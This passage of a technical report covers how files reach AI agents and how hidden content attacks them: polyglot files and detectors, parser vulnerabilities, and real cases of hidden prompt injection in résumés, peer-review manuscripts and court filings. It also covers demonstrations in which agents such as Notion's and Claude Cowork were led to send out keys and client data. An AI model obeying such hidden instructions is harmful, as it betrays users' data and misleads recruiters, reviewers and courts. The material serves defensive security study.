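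On a web page, the path also depends on where the author put the SVG. If its source is part of the HTML, an agent that reads raw HTML receives it. If the page links to a separate file, the HTML contains only the link and any alt text. An accessibility tree may use an SVG's title as the image's name.

A safety check can therefore examine a different version from the one the model reads. If it inspects only the rendered SVG, it will miss a comment in the source. Scanning the source will find the comment but may not show which words are visible.

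Koide and colleagues tested eight hiding places, including a transparent SVG at the top of the page. They grouped its results with those for tiny text drawn in the page's footer. These pictures generally fooled the models less often than hidden text did, and their success depended on how well a model could read faint images. The models received both the HTML and a screenshot, so the results don't show whether they read the SVG as source code or as a picture.

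### Scripts and macros

Code in a file can affect an agent when software runs it or when the model reads it as text. Often neither happens, because the extractor or renderer skips the code.

| Code | Software runs it if | The model reads it if | Neither happens if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script in a web page | The agent opens the page in an ordinary browser | The agent receives raw HTML | A program downloads the page and keeps only its text |
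| Script in an SVG | A browser opens the SVG as a page of its own | The agent opens the source | A web page shows the file as an ordinary image |
| JavaScript in a PDF | The viewer supports it, as Adobe Acrobat does | A tool prints the PDF's internal code | An extractor takes only the text of the pages |
| Macro in an Office file | Office opens the file with macros enabled | A specialised tool extracts the macro | An extractor reads only the document's text |

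Browsing agents normally need to run scripts, since many pages load their text and buttons that way. The accessibility tree and the screenshot then contain the scripts' output but not their source code. Khodayari and colleagues waited 30 seconds on each page for its scripts to finish. They also warn that a website could show an injection only to certain AI agents and send harmless content to everyone else. Their survey would have missed such a site, as would a person checking the page.

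Embedded scripts are more dangerous when a company converts files on its own servers. If it uses a full browser to turn a customer's HTML or SVG into an image, scripts in the file may run on those servers. The harm depends on whether the company disables scripts and isolates the browser from its network.

PDF scripts mostly serve forms, for example by adding up a column or checking a date. An extractor that doesn't run them returns the values saved in the file, so a form's total could differ between Acrobat and the model's context. The saved result of an Excel formula can differ from the recalculated one in the same way.

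Attackers have long used Word and Excel macros to spread malware, and Microsoft now blocks macros by default in files from the internet. Extractors such as python-docx and openpyxl read a file without starting Office, so they don't run its macros. If a service uses LibreOffice to render the pages, LibreOffice's macro settings determine whether macros run.

The web studies cover code that models read as text. Hidden scripts had little effect in Verma and Yadav's test, succeeding twice on one model and never on the other. In the phishing test, script and HTML comments were among the more effective hiding places. The live survey found 318 injections in JavaScript comments, on 13 hosts, and 1,716 in JSON data. Most of the JSON injections were in descriptions for search engines, which web pages store inside script tags but browsers don't run. None of these attacks required the code to run, so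 disabling scripts would not have kept the text from a model that received the raw HTML.

A model is less likely to read macros by accident. Office stores them in a compressed binary part of the file, so an agent that unzips a Word document and reads its XML won't see the macro's source. But an agent asked to review a macro must extract the source, and will then read the programmer's comments too. Those comments may be false, though false comments didn't sway the models in Thornton's experiment.

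## Polyglot files, mislabelled files and parser flaws

The programs that process an uploaded file usually agree on its format, but one may treat it as a photo while another treats the same bytes as an archive. Attackers build polyglot files to cause such disagreements, and a wrong extension can cause them by accident. A malformed file can also exploit a flaw in a parser before a model reads anything.

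### Why one file can be valid in two formats

A program that opens a PNG image starts at the first byte and stops when it has the complete picture. A program that opens a ZIP archive looks for an index at the end of the file and ignores unrelated data at the beginning. The same file can therefore be both a valid image and a valid archive, as Kaspersky's *A dangerous matryoshka* (2026) explains, and neither program warns the user because both are working correctly.

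Some formats have such loose rules that a program searches the file for anything it can use. For example, the Windows component that runs HTML applications, which are small programs written like web pages, skips data it can't interpret. The software that runs PHP, a common language for web servers, is similarly tolerant. Many formats also leave room for comments or padding, which most programs ignore.

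Much of this flexibility is deliberate. *Where the Polyglots Are* (Koch, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) gives ZIP and DICOM, the standard format for medical scans, as examples. It also cites a harmless use of polyglots, a 2019 proposal to make microscope images valid as both DICOM and TIFF so that older software can open them. Even the Word report is valid in two formats, because every .docx file is also a ZIP archive. Such files become a security risk when one program checks them as one format and another program uses them as the other.

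Koch and colleagues describe an early polyglot attack that Popescu demonstrated in 2012. One file was both a PDF and a TIFF image. Each showed a bank transfer, but the amount in the TIFF was much larger. A customer who opened the PDF and signed it digitally also signed the TIFF without seeing it. The bytes never changed, so the signature was still valid when the bank opened the file as an image.

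If every format had to put its signature at the same position, no file could have two formats, because two signatures can't occupy the same bytes. Koch and colleagues found this rule impractical for existing formats because it would invalidate an enormous number of files, but they recommend it for new formats, along with a ban on unused space.

### One photo on an agent's ingestion path

Suppose the holiday photo is also a valid ZIP archive. The SyncCrypt malware used such a file. The table shows how each part of a typical agent's software handles the photo.

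| Step | How it decides the format | How it treats the file |
|---|---|---|
| Upload check | Extension, declared type or signature bytes | As a photo, because all three agree |
| Malware scanner | Often the first format it recognises | As a photo, perhaps without examining the archive |
| Image preparation | By decoding the picture | As a photo, passing on only the pixels |
| Agent with a command line | By the program it chooses to run | As a photo in an image viewer, as an archive in an unpacking program |

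When the service processes the file as an image, the model receives only the picture, so the archive can't influence it. If the service keeps a copy of the original file, the archive may still be in it. An agent with access to that copy could unpack the archive, and the model would then read text that the upload check didn't examine. Most agents have no reason to unpack a photo, but one that examines suspicious files might, since some analysis programs are designed to find files inside other files.

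This sequence is an inference from how such programs work, but Jana and Shmatikov tested the scanner's part in it in 2012 and got ambiguous files past 20 of 36 malware detectors. They found that a detector may stop at the first format it recognises and look only for malware of that type. Checking every file against every format would be safer, but they considered it too slow.

In a 2020 evaluation by Bridges and colleagues, four commercial detectors missed all 199 malicious files that were both JPEG images and Java programs. Koch and colleagues suspect that the detectors classified the files as photos and never examined the Java code, though they can't prove it.

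Two programs can also read the same file differently even when they both recognise its format. Kaspersky describes an experiment in which researchers joined two ordinary ZIP archives. Some archive programs showed only the contents of the first, some only those of the second, and some both. If a company's scanner and its agent use different archive programs, the scanner may approve the file after checking one archive, while the agent opens the other.

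### Polyglots in real attacks

Koch and colleagues believe theirs is the first survey of polyglots in real attacks. Between November 2022 and January 2023 they searched public security reports, then obtained the files from two malware databases. They found 15 attacks that used polyglots and 30 different files. They excluded files that merely contained encrypted malicious data, because no standard program could open that data as a second format.

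| Apparent format | Second format | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Image | PHP script for a web server | 10 |
| Windows program or library | HTML application | 10 |
| Image | HTML application | 4 |
| Windows installer | Java program | 3 |
| Image | ZIP or RAR archive | 2 |
| Windows help file | HTML application | 1 |

Just over half of the files looked like images, probably because websites accept images from strangers and examine them less closely than programs. A PHP script inside an image can give an attacker control of the server that stores it. In most of the other attacks, the polyglot helped install malware on a victim's own computer. The criminals behind IcedID, a widespread banking trojan, used a help file that displayed a harmless window while its second format started the malware. Attacks linked to the North Korean group Lazarus used a bitmap image that was also an HTML application.

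Attackers also used several polyglots to abuse digital signatures. Flaws in Windows let them add a second format to a signed program or installer without invalidating the signature, so Windows still trusted the file. One of these flaws went unpatched for at least two years.

Kaspersky described more cases in August 2026. The group Head Mare sent victims a ZIP archive that was also a Windows program. Attackers spreading StrelaStealer, which steals email passwords, used a file that was both a web page and a Windows library. The victim saw the page while the library ran. Kaspersky says such files have become more common in recent years but gives no figures.

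In all these attacks, some program had to run the code in the second format. An AI service that only extracts text or decodes pixels doesn't run that code, so most of these files probably wouldn't have affected it. The risk is greater for an agent that can start programs, and for the web server behind any upload page.

Most of Kaspersky's advice is ordinary security practice. It recommends limiting which applications may run, examining unusual attachments closely, and setting an alert for odd pairings of a program and a file, such as the component for HTML applications opening a help file. A company could set similar alerts on an agent's log of tool calls, for example to flag a photo sent to an unpacking program.

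### Identification tools and PolyConv

A company could try to reject polyglots at upload. Koch and colleagues tested whether five existing programs can recognise them, including *file*, a standard utility for identifying formats, and polyfile, which Trail of Bits wrote to detect unusual files. To get enough examples, the researchers combined harmless files in the ways they had seen in real attacks. They have not published the program they used to combine the files because attackers could misuse it.

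Of the existing tools, polyfile was the best at detecting whether a file was a polyglot, with an F1 score of 93.32%. Another tool, polydet, was the best at naming every format in a file, scoring 83.74%. The tools raised relatively few false alarms but missed many polyglots. The *file* utility was very accurate at identifying the first format in a file but poor at noticing another. It also labelled JavaScript and PowerShell scripts as plain text, because neither format has signature bytes.

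The researchers then trained their own detector, PolyConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes without first determining its format. They adapted it from MalConv, an earlier malware detector, mainly by having it examine 16 bytes at a time instead of 512 so that it could detect a very short script inside a large image. One version decides whether a file is a polyglot and had an F1 score of 99.20%. Another identifies which formats the file contains and scored 99.47%. A security system can then send the file to the right scanner for each format.

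These scores need some caution because about 96% of the test files were polyglots, whereas almost none of the files that people upload to a real service are. A program that called every file a polyglot would have an F1 score of almost 98% on this test, assuming the researchers calculated F1 in the usual way. The score is therefore a poor guide to how many ordinary photos PolyConv would reject, which is what the operator of an upload page most needs to know. The researchers kept the source files for training and testing separate, so the network can't have succeeded by memorising them.

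The ordinary files in the data set came from 13 formats, including JPEG, PNG and ZIP but not PDF or .docx, which people often upload to AI products. The researchers don't promise good results on formats outside the training data. They recommend polyfile for filtering and polydet for analysis until someone trains a detector on a wider range of formats.

### Rebuilding images with ImSan

Defenders can also remove the second format without detecting it. Koch and colleagues built ImSan, a small program that opens an image with Pillow, a common image library, and writes only the data needed to display the picture to a new file, leaving out metadata and everything else. This is a simple form of content disarm and reconstruction, which means building a new file from the permitted parts of an untrusted one.

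ImSan, which rebuilds images, disarmed all 392 polyglots in a random sample of the image files. The sample was small because the researchers checked each result by hand instead of trusting their own detector. Their matching rules for finding foreign content in images caught only 82% of the polyglots. Rebuilding worked better because it doesn't require recognizing the second format.

ImSan works only with image formats that Pillow can both read and write, and it doesn't handle PDF or Office files. The researchers advise running it in an isolated environment, since a malicious image might exploit a flaw in Pillow. For an AI system, rebuilding an image would also remove captions and other metadata but preserve any instructions drawn in the pixels.

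Koch and colleagues recommend rebuilding files wherever a tool can do so reliably, and using a detector for more complicated formats. They did not test commercial file-rebuilding products, so ImSan's perfect score is not evidence of how well those products work.

### AI upload pages and the missing case

The published version of *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (Koch, Oesch and colleagues, 2025) describes polyglots in its abstract as a problem for "file-upload and generative AI web interfaces" that rely on a file's format to decide how to handle it safely. The 2024 version mentioned malware detectors and upload tools but not AI. The reasoning is sound, because AI products accept files from strangers and choose a parser according to the format. But the results in the abstract concern real attacks, identification tools and image cleaning, and don't include a test of ChatGPT, Claude,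 Gemini or any other AI product.

There appears to be no public report of anyone using a true polyglot against an AI agent. Some articles use the word for other attacks. InstaTunnel's *Multimodal Prompt Injection* (2026), for instance, describes a "polyglot" SVG attack in which a picture contains hidden text for a model. An SVG is XML by design, and hidden text doesn't make it valid in a second format, so a polyglot detector would be the wrong defence.

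The closest recent case is a flaw in Magento and Adobe Commerce, two related systems for running online stores, which the security company Sansec describes in *PolyShell* (2026). The flaw lets anyone upload code disguised as an image, without logging in. Depending on the store's configuration, the attacker can then run the code or take over accounts. Sansec saw attacks on 79.5% of all the stores, and when it reported this there was no official patch for the versions in normal use.

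PolyShell shows that attackers use polyglots on a large scale when an upload page accepts them. An AI company's upload page could have a similar flaw, but the damage would come from the web server running the file's code and would not involve the model. A polyglot that changes what an agent reads or does is technically plausible, but nobody has publicly demonstrated one. Attackers may have little incentive to build one, since ordinary hidden text has worked on many products and takes less skill.

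### Wrong extensions and wrong labels

Two programs can identify the same file as different types even if it isn't a polyglot, for example when someone has renamed a photo or saved it with the wrong extension. When Koch and colleagues collected ordinary files from GitHub, they had to discard those whose extension didn't match the contents, such as a JPEG named as a PNG. A system that treats every mismatch as an attack will therefore reject some legitimate files.

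The effect of mislabelling a file depends on how each program identifies file types. MarkItDown's image converter, for example, accepts files with the extensions .jpg, .jpeg and .png or the corresponding declared types. A photo labelled as another type may go to a different converter or fail. This is usually just a nuisance that the user notices when the agent can't read the file.

A mismatch is more serious when both interpretations produce a plausible result. A service that handles a web page as HTML may keep only its visible text. If the same page is labelled "plain text", the service may pass on the source, including comments hidden from visitors. Signature bytes often don't help here, because text formats may not have any.

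Attackers have combined a false extension with a polyglot. In a case that the Japanese security centre JPCERT documented and Kaspersky retells, a file began as a PDF but had the extension .doc. Kaspersky says most security products judge a file by its beginning and ignore the extension, which is sensible when the extension is false. Most scanners therefore classified this file as a harmless PDF. But the victim's computer uses the extension to choose the program, so Microsoft Office opened the file as a Word document containing malicious macros.

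An AI service faces the same choice. If its scanner goes by the signature and its extractor by the extension, they may examine different content. A safer design determines the format once, uses that decision at every later step, and rejects any file whose extension, declared type and signature don't match. This check would have stopped the JPCERT file but not the holiday photo with an archive inside, because all three correctly identify the photo as a JPEG.

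### ExifTool and the age of a security check

Even a service that identifies every format correctly has to parse the file. ExifTool, which MarkItDown uses to read image metadata, had one of the best-known parser flaws, publicly identified as CVE-2021-22204. Bowling (2021), who found the flaw, announced in *CVE-2021-22204 ExifTool* that a malicious image could make the program run an attacker's code.

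The faulty code handled DjVu, a format for scanned documents, but Bowling warned that many other valid formats could trigger it, so accepting only photos did not reliably protect against the flaw. It affected versions 7.44 to 12.23. Attackers used it, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited flaws in November 2021, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2021).

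MarkItDown therefore checks that ExifTool is version 12.24 or later. Administrators install ExifTool separately, so without this check, an up-to-date copy of MarkItDown could pass strangers' photos to an older version with a serious, well-known flaw.

MarkItDown's version check is now out of date, because its minimum of ExifTool 12.24 allows versions with another flaw. In March 2026, Kaspersky (2026) described CVE-2026-3102, which lets a malicious image run commands on a Mac with ExifTool 13.49 or earlier. A Kaspersky researcher said that the attack works only if someone runs ExifTool with certain commands, so MarkItDown may not expose its users to it. The risk is harder to assess for an agent that writes its own commands, because it might use the ones the attack needs.

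ExifTool's version history marks three later releases as security updates: 13.53 for Windows in March, 13.54 in April and 13.59 in May 2026. The latest production release is 13.55, from April, and the versions after it are development releases. An administrator who installs only production releases therefore doesn't have the May update.

### Apache Tika, document loaders and model servers

Apache Tika is a particularly exposed extractor because it reads so many formats. Apache Tika's *Security*, an incomplete list of past flaws in Tika and the libraries it uses, has almost 60 entries involving PDFs, spreadsheets, music files, Photoshop images and many other formats. Most let a malformed file crash the program, use up its memory or keep it running forever. One involved a damaged ToUnicode table, a part of a PDF font that can also make extracted text differ from what the page shows.

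The most serious recent flaw was in Tika's handling of forms inside PDFs. SecurityWeek reports that the flaw received the maximum severity score of 10 and could leak information, cause a crash or possibly allow remote control of the server. Ubuntu's security notice *USN-8324-1* (2026) says an attacker could obtain sensitive information or make the server send requests to internal systems.

The first warning, in August 2025, listed only Tika's PDF module as affected. In December, Allison (2025) explained in *CVE-2025-66516* that the fault was in Tika's core, so anyone who had updated only the PDF module was still vulnerable. Ubuntu released its fix more than five months later, in May 2026. A company that acts promptly on a warning can still be exposed if the warning is incomplete or its supplier is slow to release a fix.

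*CVE-2026-66755* (Allison, 2026), announced in July 2026, describes a flaw that can make Tika read other files on the server and include their contents in the extracted text. To exploit it, an attacker must be able to place files in a folder that Tika will process. If an AI system passes the extracted text to a model, a private file could enter the model's context and then appear in an answer. The flaw is in the parser for a scientific data format, so it affects only systems that include that parser. *CVE-2026-66756* (Allison, 2026), announced the same day, describes a less widespread problem in test versions of Tika's server, which accepted configuration settings even when the administrator had disabled unsafe features.

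Programs written for AI have similar flaws. Unstructured, a document loader that prepares files for language models, could write or overwrite any file on the server when it processed a malicious Outlook email with an attachment. OSV's *CVE-2025-64712* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. An agent that reads a public inbox receives this kind of file from strangers.

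Parsers also run inside model servers, the programs that operate a model and answer requests. In vLLM, an open-source model server, an error message about an invalid image revealed information that made another flaw in image and video decoding easier to exploit, according to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. Together, the two flaws could let an attacker run code on the server. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* calls the problem critical because the attacker needs neither an account nor any action by a user. In August 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-73560* described a different flaw, in which one of vLLM's image loaders did not apply limits on the files and websites it could access.

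| Software | Flaw | Affected versions | Possible effect | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExifTool | CVE-2021-22204 | 7.44 to 12.23 | Runs an attacker's code | 12.24 |
| ExifTool on macOS | CVE-2026-3102 | 13.49 and earlier | Runs an attacker's commands | 13.50 |
| Apache Tika | CVE-2025-66516 | Core 1.13 to 3.2.1 | Leaks data or contacts other servers | Core 3.2.2 |
| Apache Tika, scientific module | CVE-2026-66755 | 1.8 to 3.3.1 and 4.0.0-alpha-1 | Adds other files to the extracted text | 3.3.2 and 4.0.0-beta-1 |
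| Apache Tika server | CVE-2026-66756 | 4.0.0-alpha-1 until the beta | Accepts settings it should refuse | 4.0.0-beta-1 |
| Unstructured | CVE-2025-64712 | Before 0.18.18 | Writes or overwrites files | 0.18.18 |
| vLLM | CVE-2026-22778 | 0.8.3 until 0.14.1 | Runs an attacker's code | 0.14.1 |
| vLLM | CVE-2026-12491 | 0.11.0 until 0.24.0 | Gives the model an altered picture | 0.24.0 |
| vLLM | CVE-2026-73560 | Before 0.26.0 | Reads files or contacts other servers | 0.26.0 |

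Updates fix the known flaws, and running parsers in isolation limits the harm from unknown ones.

CVE-2026-12491 differs from the other flaws in the table because it can make the model's answer wrong rather than harm the server. OSV's *CVE-2026-12491* (2026) reports that vLLM mishandled EXIF orientation and one form of PNG transparency, so a model could misinterpret an image. GitLab's *GHSA-8jr5-v98p-w75m* (2026) adds that the model received some photos in a different orientation from the one people see, and that faint parts of a transparent image could become visible to it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not specify in their image guides how they handle orientation or transparency of this kind. vLLM's developers treated the mismatch between what people and the model see as a security flaw and fixed it in version 0.24.0.

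## Incidents and product tests

Job applicants, researchers and litigants have hidden text meant for AI systems in documents they sent to others. These cases are better evidence of a practical threat than laboratory tests because the recipients did not arrange them. But most became public only because somebody noticed the text, and a misled reader may never have a reason to look for it, so the public record documents attempts much better than their effects.

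### Résumés

Louis Taylor, a British recruiter, turned all the text in a résumé black and found a line at the bottom addressed to ChatGPT. The applicant had used white text to instruct the chatbot to describe him as exceptionally well qualified. The case appears in The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it*, a reprint of a New York Times article from October 2025. Applicants had been sharing the trick on TikTok and Reddit. Some had previously hidden keywords in the same way to get past simpler screening software.

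ManpowerGroup, the largest staffing company in the United States, finds hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. In *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?* (Dodds, 2025), Max Leaming, the company's head of data analytics, said the share of all its résumés with hidden text was probably in single digits. Greenhouse, whose hiring software handles some 300 million applications a year, estimated that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick, with a higher rate for jobs in technology, cryptocurrency and cybersecurity. The two companies' figures measure different things, as ManpowerGroup counts hidden text, which can include keywords as well as instructions.

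The Star reports that one job applicant wrote more than 120 lines of code to influence an AI system and hid them in the file data of a headshot. This is the clearest public case of an outsider trying to reach a model through the non-visible part of an image file. The article reports no effect. The code would probably have reached a model only if the hiring software converted the photo's metadata to text.

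The evidence that hidden text gets people interviews is a few personal accounts. A recent graduate got one interview from about 60 applications with her normal résumé, then six from about 30 after adding hidden prompts, and one of those employers hired her. Luck alone would rarely produce such a large difference, but she may have applied to different employers or at a better time of year, and applicants who succeed have more reason to tell a reporter. A London consultant was invited to five interviews within days of uploading his altered résumé to the job site Indeed, but at least one recruiter found the prompt and rejected him. The applicant Taylor caught did not get the job.

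People in recruitment mostly doubt that the trick works. Leaming told Dodds that the odds of success had been "okay" two years earlier but were now "incredibly slim", because his company extracts only the parts of a résumé it considers important. The recruiting consultant Mike Peditto could not name a legitimate applicant-tracking system that the trick would fool. These systems compare a résumé with the employer's criteria, so general praise adds little, and most of them show recruiters all the text, including the white text. But Leaming has an interest in making his company's screening sound effective, and the Star reports that some prompts still got through and were discovered only afterwards, including one that told the system always to rank a particular candidate first.

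Employers have responded by updating their software and sometimes rejecting the applicants. Natalie Park, who recruits for the e-commerce company Commercetools, finds hidden text in résumés almost every week and rejects those candidates. Leaming is more lenient, partly because a recruiter or résumé-sending service may have added the text without the applicant's knowledge.

### Research manuscripts and AI-written reviews

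Scientific conferences ask researchers to review one another's papers, and some reviewers have a chatbot do it. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden prompts in 17 preprints, which are papers posted online before formal publication. The papers came from 14 institutions in eight countries, and most were in computer science. Each prompt was a request to AI reviewers for a favourable review, one to three sentences long and written in white or tiny text.

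An author at KAIST in South Korea called the hidden prompts inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn from a conference. A professor at Waseda University in Japan defended them as a check on reviewers who use AI where the rules forbid it. That defence would be more convincing if the prompts had only exposed the use of AI, but they also asked for praise, which benefits the author. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, declared that hiding a prompt to obtain a favourable review is scientific misconduct.

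Nobody has shown that any of the 17 papers received a better review because of its prompt. The best evidence that such text works comes from the organisers of ICML 2026, who sent reviewers PDFs containing hidden instructions for any AI model to include certain phrases in its review. The organisers then searched the reviews for those phrases. They penalised only reviewers who had agreed to work without AI.

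The conference reported in March 2026 that the organisers had identified 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. A person checked each flagged review. The organisers then rejected 497 papers connected to those reviewers, because the conference requires many authors to review in return for having their own work considered.

The 795 reviews show that hidden text in a PDF reached models and changed what they wrote in everyday use, with whatever AI tools the reviewers had chosen. The reviewers submitted the inserted phrases, apparently without noticing them. The method's success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many other reviewers used AI. Adding a harmless phrase is also a smaller change than turning a negative verdict into a positive one.

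### Court filings in Brazil

Brazil's courts use AI on a large scale, which gives litigants a reason to include text aimed at it in their filings. Sagin reports in *Quando a petição vira armadilha* that by 2023 the National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, had a database of about 144 million cases in plain text. Plain text doesn't preserve font colour, so words that were white in the original filing look the same as the rest.

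On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, Pará, issued what Sagin describes as Brazil's first public penalty for lawyers who hid a prompt in a filing. The two lawyers had used white text to instruct AI systems to contest the claim only superficially and leave its documents unchallenged. The most likely target was an AI tool used by the defendant's lawyer, since contesting a claim is the defendant's job. The lawyers said they had meant to protect their client from AI. The defendant never answered the claim, so there was no defence to weaken. The court still fined the lawyers 10% of the amount in dispute, ruling that the offence was complete once they had filed the document.

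Accounts differ on whether the judge or the court's AI found the text. Sagin writes that the judge noticed oddities in the document and changed the font colour. Marques's *Prompt injection* credits Galileu, an AI system that helps labour courts draft rulings, and Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* also credits the court's AI. If these two accounts are right, the AI read the instruction and reported it instead of following it.

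More cases soon followed. *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA* (Tavares, 2026) describes a petition against a bank in São Paulo with hidden text asking an AI agent to grant the author's requests. A lawyer filed it in 2025, but the court did not find the text until 2026. In Ibirité, Minas Gerais, hidden text on all 20 pages of an appeal asked chatbots to favour the author in any summary. The opposing bank's lawyers found the text and told the court.

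The Supreme Federal Court, Brazil's highest court, reported its first case of hidden text in a filing in September. According to *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado* (Macia, 2026), the passage appeared twice and contained more than 400 words of legal argument and a suggested outcome. The lawyer admitted adding it and said he had acted out of distress because lower courts had not considered his argument. Justice Cristiano Zanin, who handled the case, said he does not use AI in his analyses, so the text probably had no effect on him.

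Days later, Justice Alexandre de Moraes fined another lawyer. According to Pontes (2026), in *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*, the lawyer denied adding the hidden instruction and said a colleague had prepared the document he filed. The São Paulo law firm also said that many people had worked on its filings and that it was investigating where the text came from. Finding hidden text does not establish who wrote it, which makes penalties harder to apply fairly.

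| Court | Decision in 2026 | Who found the text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour court, Parauapebas | 12 May | The judge or the court's AI, depending on the account | Fine of about R$84,250 ($16,000) |
| State court, São Paulo | 19 May | The court, using AI tools under supervision | Judge demanded an explanation |
| State court, Ibirité | 29 May | The opposing bank's lawyers | Fine of R$8,100 |
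| Superior Court, Connecticut | 6 August | The judge, reading on paper | Loss of electronic filing |
| Supreme Federal Court, Brazil | Voting began 25 September | The court's technology staff | Two justices voted for a fine of R$3,242 |
| Supreme Federal Court, Brazil | 30 September | The court's technical staff | Fine of R$5,000 |

The largest count comes from the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), Brazil's top court for most questions that don't involve the constitution. It opened an internal investigation on 20 May and by 11 November had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings (Bonin, 2026, *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*). The court had begun to search for them using computers it had bought for AI, according to the August minutes of its technology committee (*Ata da Reuniao da Comissao de tecnologia*, 2026), so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that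 lawyers are using hidden commands more often. There may be more in older filings.

Luis Felipe Salomão, a justice at the STJ, told Bonin that all the systems the court uses in its daily work have barriers against this kind of fraud. Sagin found little public evidence of technical filters in Brazilian courts in general. The main protections were records of what the AI did, staff training, and mandatory human review, which helps only if the reviewer reads the filing as well as the summary.

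In a technical note, the National Council of Justice, CNJ (2026), says prompt injection is no longer merely a hypothetical threat. It lists file metadata and comments among the places where someone could put an instruction. None of the cases above involved metadata or comments. Where the reports describe how the author hid the text, the author used white letters on a white page.

### The Connecticut filing

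The first known American case came from a man who was suing a weight-loss clinic without a lawyer. On 24 July 2026 he filed a motion containing instructions, in white 3-point text, for any AI model reviewing the motion to agree with it and help reverse an earlier decision against him. A second filing that day contained a shorter version.

Judge Walter Spader noticed strange stretches of white space while reading the filings on paper, according to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026). Koebler reports in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (2026) that the court does not process documents with AI, so the instruction could not have influenced the court. The clinic's lawyers might have used an AI tool, but there is no sign that one misled them.

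The court warned the plaintiff and ordered him to explain himself. He hid more text in later filings, including a greeting and a link to a cartoon video. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) reports that he described the original instruction as an audit of the court's AI systems. He told Koebler that it could do no harm, because nobody would discover the text if the court used no AI, and if the court did use AI, the text would reveal it.

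The argument does not account for the possibility that the court's AI might have followed the hidden instructions. Spader also objected to the secrecy, because the other side can't answer a message it doesn't know about. He compared the hidden text to secret communication with a juror during a trial. On 6 August he withdrew the plaintiff's right to file electronically. The plaintiff can still pursue his case, but he must bring every document to the clerk's office on paper. Paper filing also prevents him from hiding text this way, because white letters leave nothing on a printed page for a text extractor to find.

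### Criminals' tools

Applicants and litigants want a favourable answer, whereas criminals would be more likely to want passwords, money or control of an account. Underhill (2026) reported in August, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, that criminals are developing tools to attack AI agents this way. That is weaker evidence than a successful attack would be. In their web survey, Khodayari and colleagues found hardly any attempts to steal secrets. Criminals may be at an early stage, or they may send files directly to victims, which a survey of public websites wouldn't detect.

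### Demonstrations on working products

Security researchers have gone much further than the applicants and litigants. In the demonstrations below, they attacked real products but used their own accounts or invented data, so nobody lost anything. The attacks show what an outsider with the same file could have done at the time.

EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, began with an email to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, it retrieved the email along with internal documents. The email's instructions could then make Copilot send information from those documents to the attacker. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. The instructions were in the body of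 the email, so the attack needed no attachment, metadata or hidden part of a document. It is relevant to file-based attacks mainly because Copilot retrieves emails and files in the same way.

In August 2025, Michael Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat of the security company Zenity showed that a shared document was enough to attack ChatGPT through Connectors, a feature that lets it read a user's Google Drive and other accounts. Their document contained instructions in tiny white text. When the user asked for a summary, ChatGPT searched the Drive for access keys and sent them to a server that the researchers controlled. The method could leak short items such as keys, but not whole documents at once. The researchers had reported the attack to OpenAI earlier that year, and OpenAI blocked the technique they used to get data out.

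CodeIntegrity, another security company, demonstrated a similar attack with a PDF in September 2025, shortly after Notion added AI agents. The PDF looked like a report on customer feedback but also contained instructions in white text. When asked to summarise it, Notion's agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, collected confidential client details from the user's workspace and sent them out through its web search tool. Notion responded by extending its detection to injections in attached files and adding checks on the links its agent opens. Those measures make the attack harder but don't guarantee that the agent will ignore hidden text.

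In January 2026, PromptArmor tested Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for working with files on a person's computer, within days of its release. The user gave Cowork access to a folder of property documents, then added a Word file presented as a "skill", a set of instructions for doing a task. Hidden text in the file made Claude upload one of the documents, which contained financial details and partial social security numbers, to the attacker's own Anthropic account.

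This case differs from the Notion one because a skill is supposed to contain instructions, so Claude had no simple rule for rejecting them. The user had also chosen to trust the file without seeing all of it. In October 2025, before Cowork existed, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had told Anthropic about the weakness that let the data out. After PromptArmor's publication, Anthropic promised an update to Cowork and repeated its advice to be careful with sensitive files.

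The clearest demonstration with metadata involves Docker, whose software packages programs into "images" (bundles of software, not pictures). An image's author can attach labels, such as a version number or a description. In February 2026, Noma Security described how an instruction in a label could mislead Ask Gordon, Docker's AI assistant. When a user asked about the image, the assistant read the label and passed the instruction to its tools. Depending on the version of the assistant, the attacker could run commands on the user's system or collect information about it.

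Docker had already fixed the problem in Docker Desktop 4.50.0, released in November 2025. The assistant now asks for confirmation before it uses a tool, and it no longer displays images from user-supplied URLs, which could be used to leak data. It can still read labels because it needs them to answer ordinary questions. OpenAI's response also focused on what data could leave the system. Such fixes limit the damage from an injected instruction, but they would not stop a label or document from causing an assistant to give the user a false answer.

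Ghostcommit, InkJect and the tests on Office documents by Li and by Liu and colleagues appeared later in 2026. The Office tests cover more products than the earlier demonstrations and measure how often each attack works, but the attacks had milder effects, since a product that repeats a false claim has not leaked anything.

### Evidence by channel

Nobody has traced a financial loss or data theft in any of these cases to hidden content in a file. The closest to real victims are employers whose screening systems ranked a candidate too highly and reviewers who submitted phrases that a conference had planted. In the table, "none known" means there is no clear public case.

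| Channel | Use by outsiders | Demonstrations on AI products | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in PDF and Word files | Résumés, manuscripts and court filings; the conference's own traps changed 795 reviews | ChatGPT, Notion, Claude Cowork and others | Real effects, but no measured loss |
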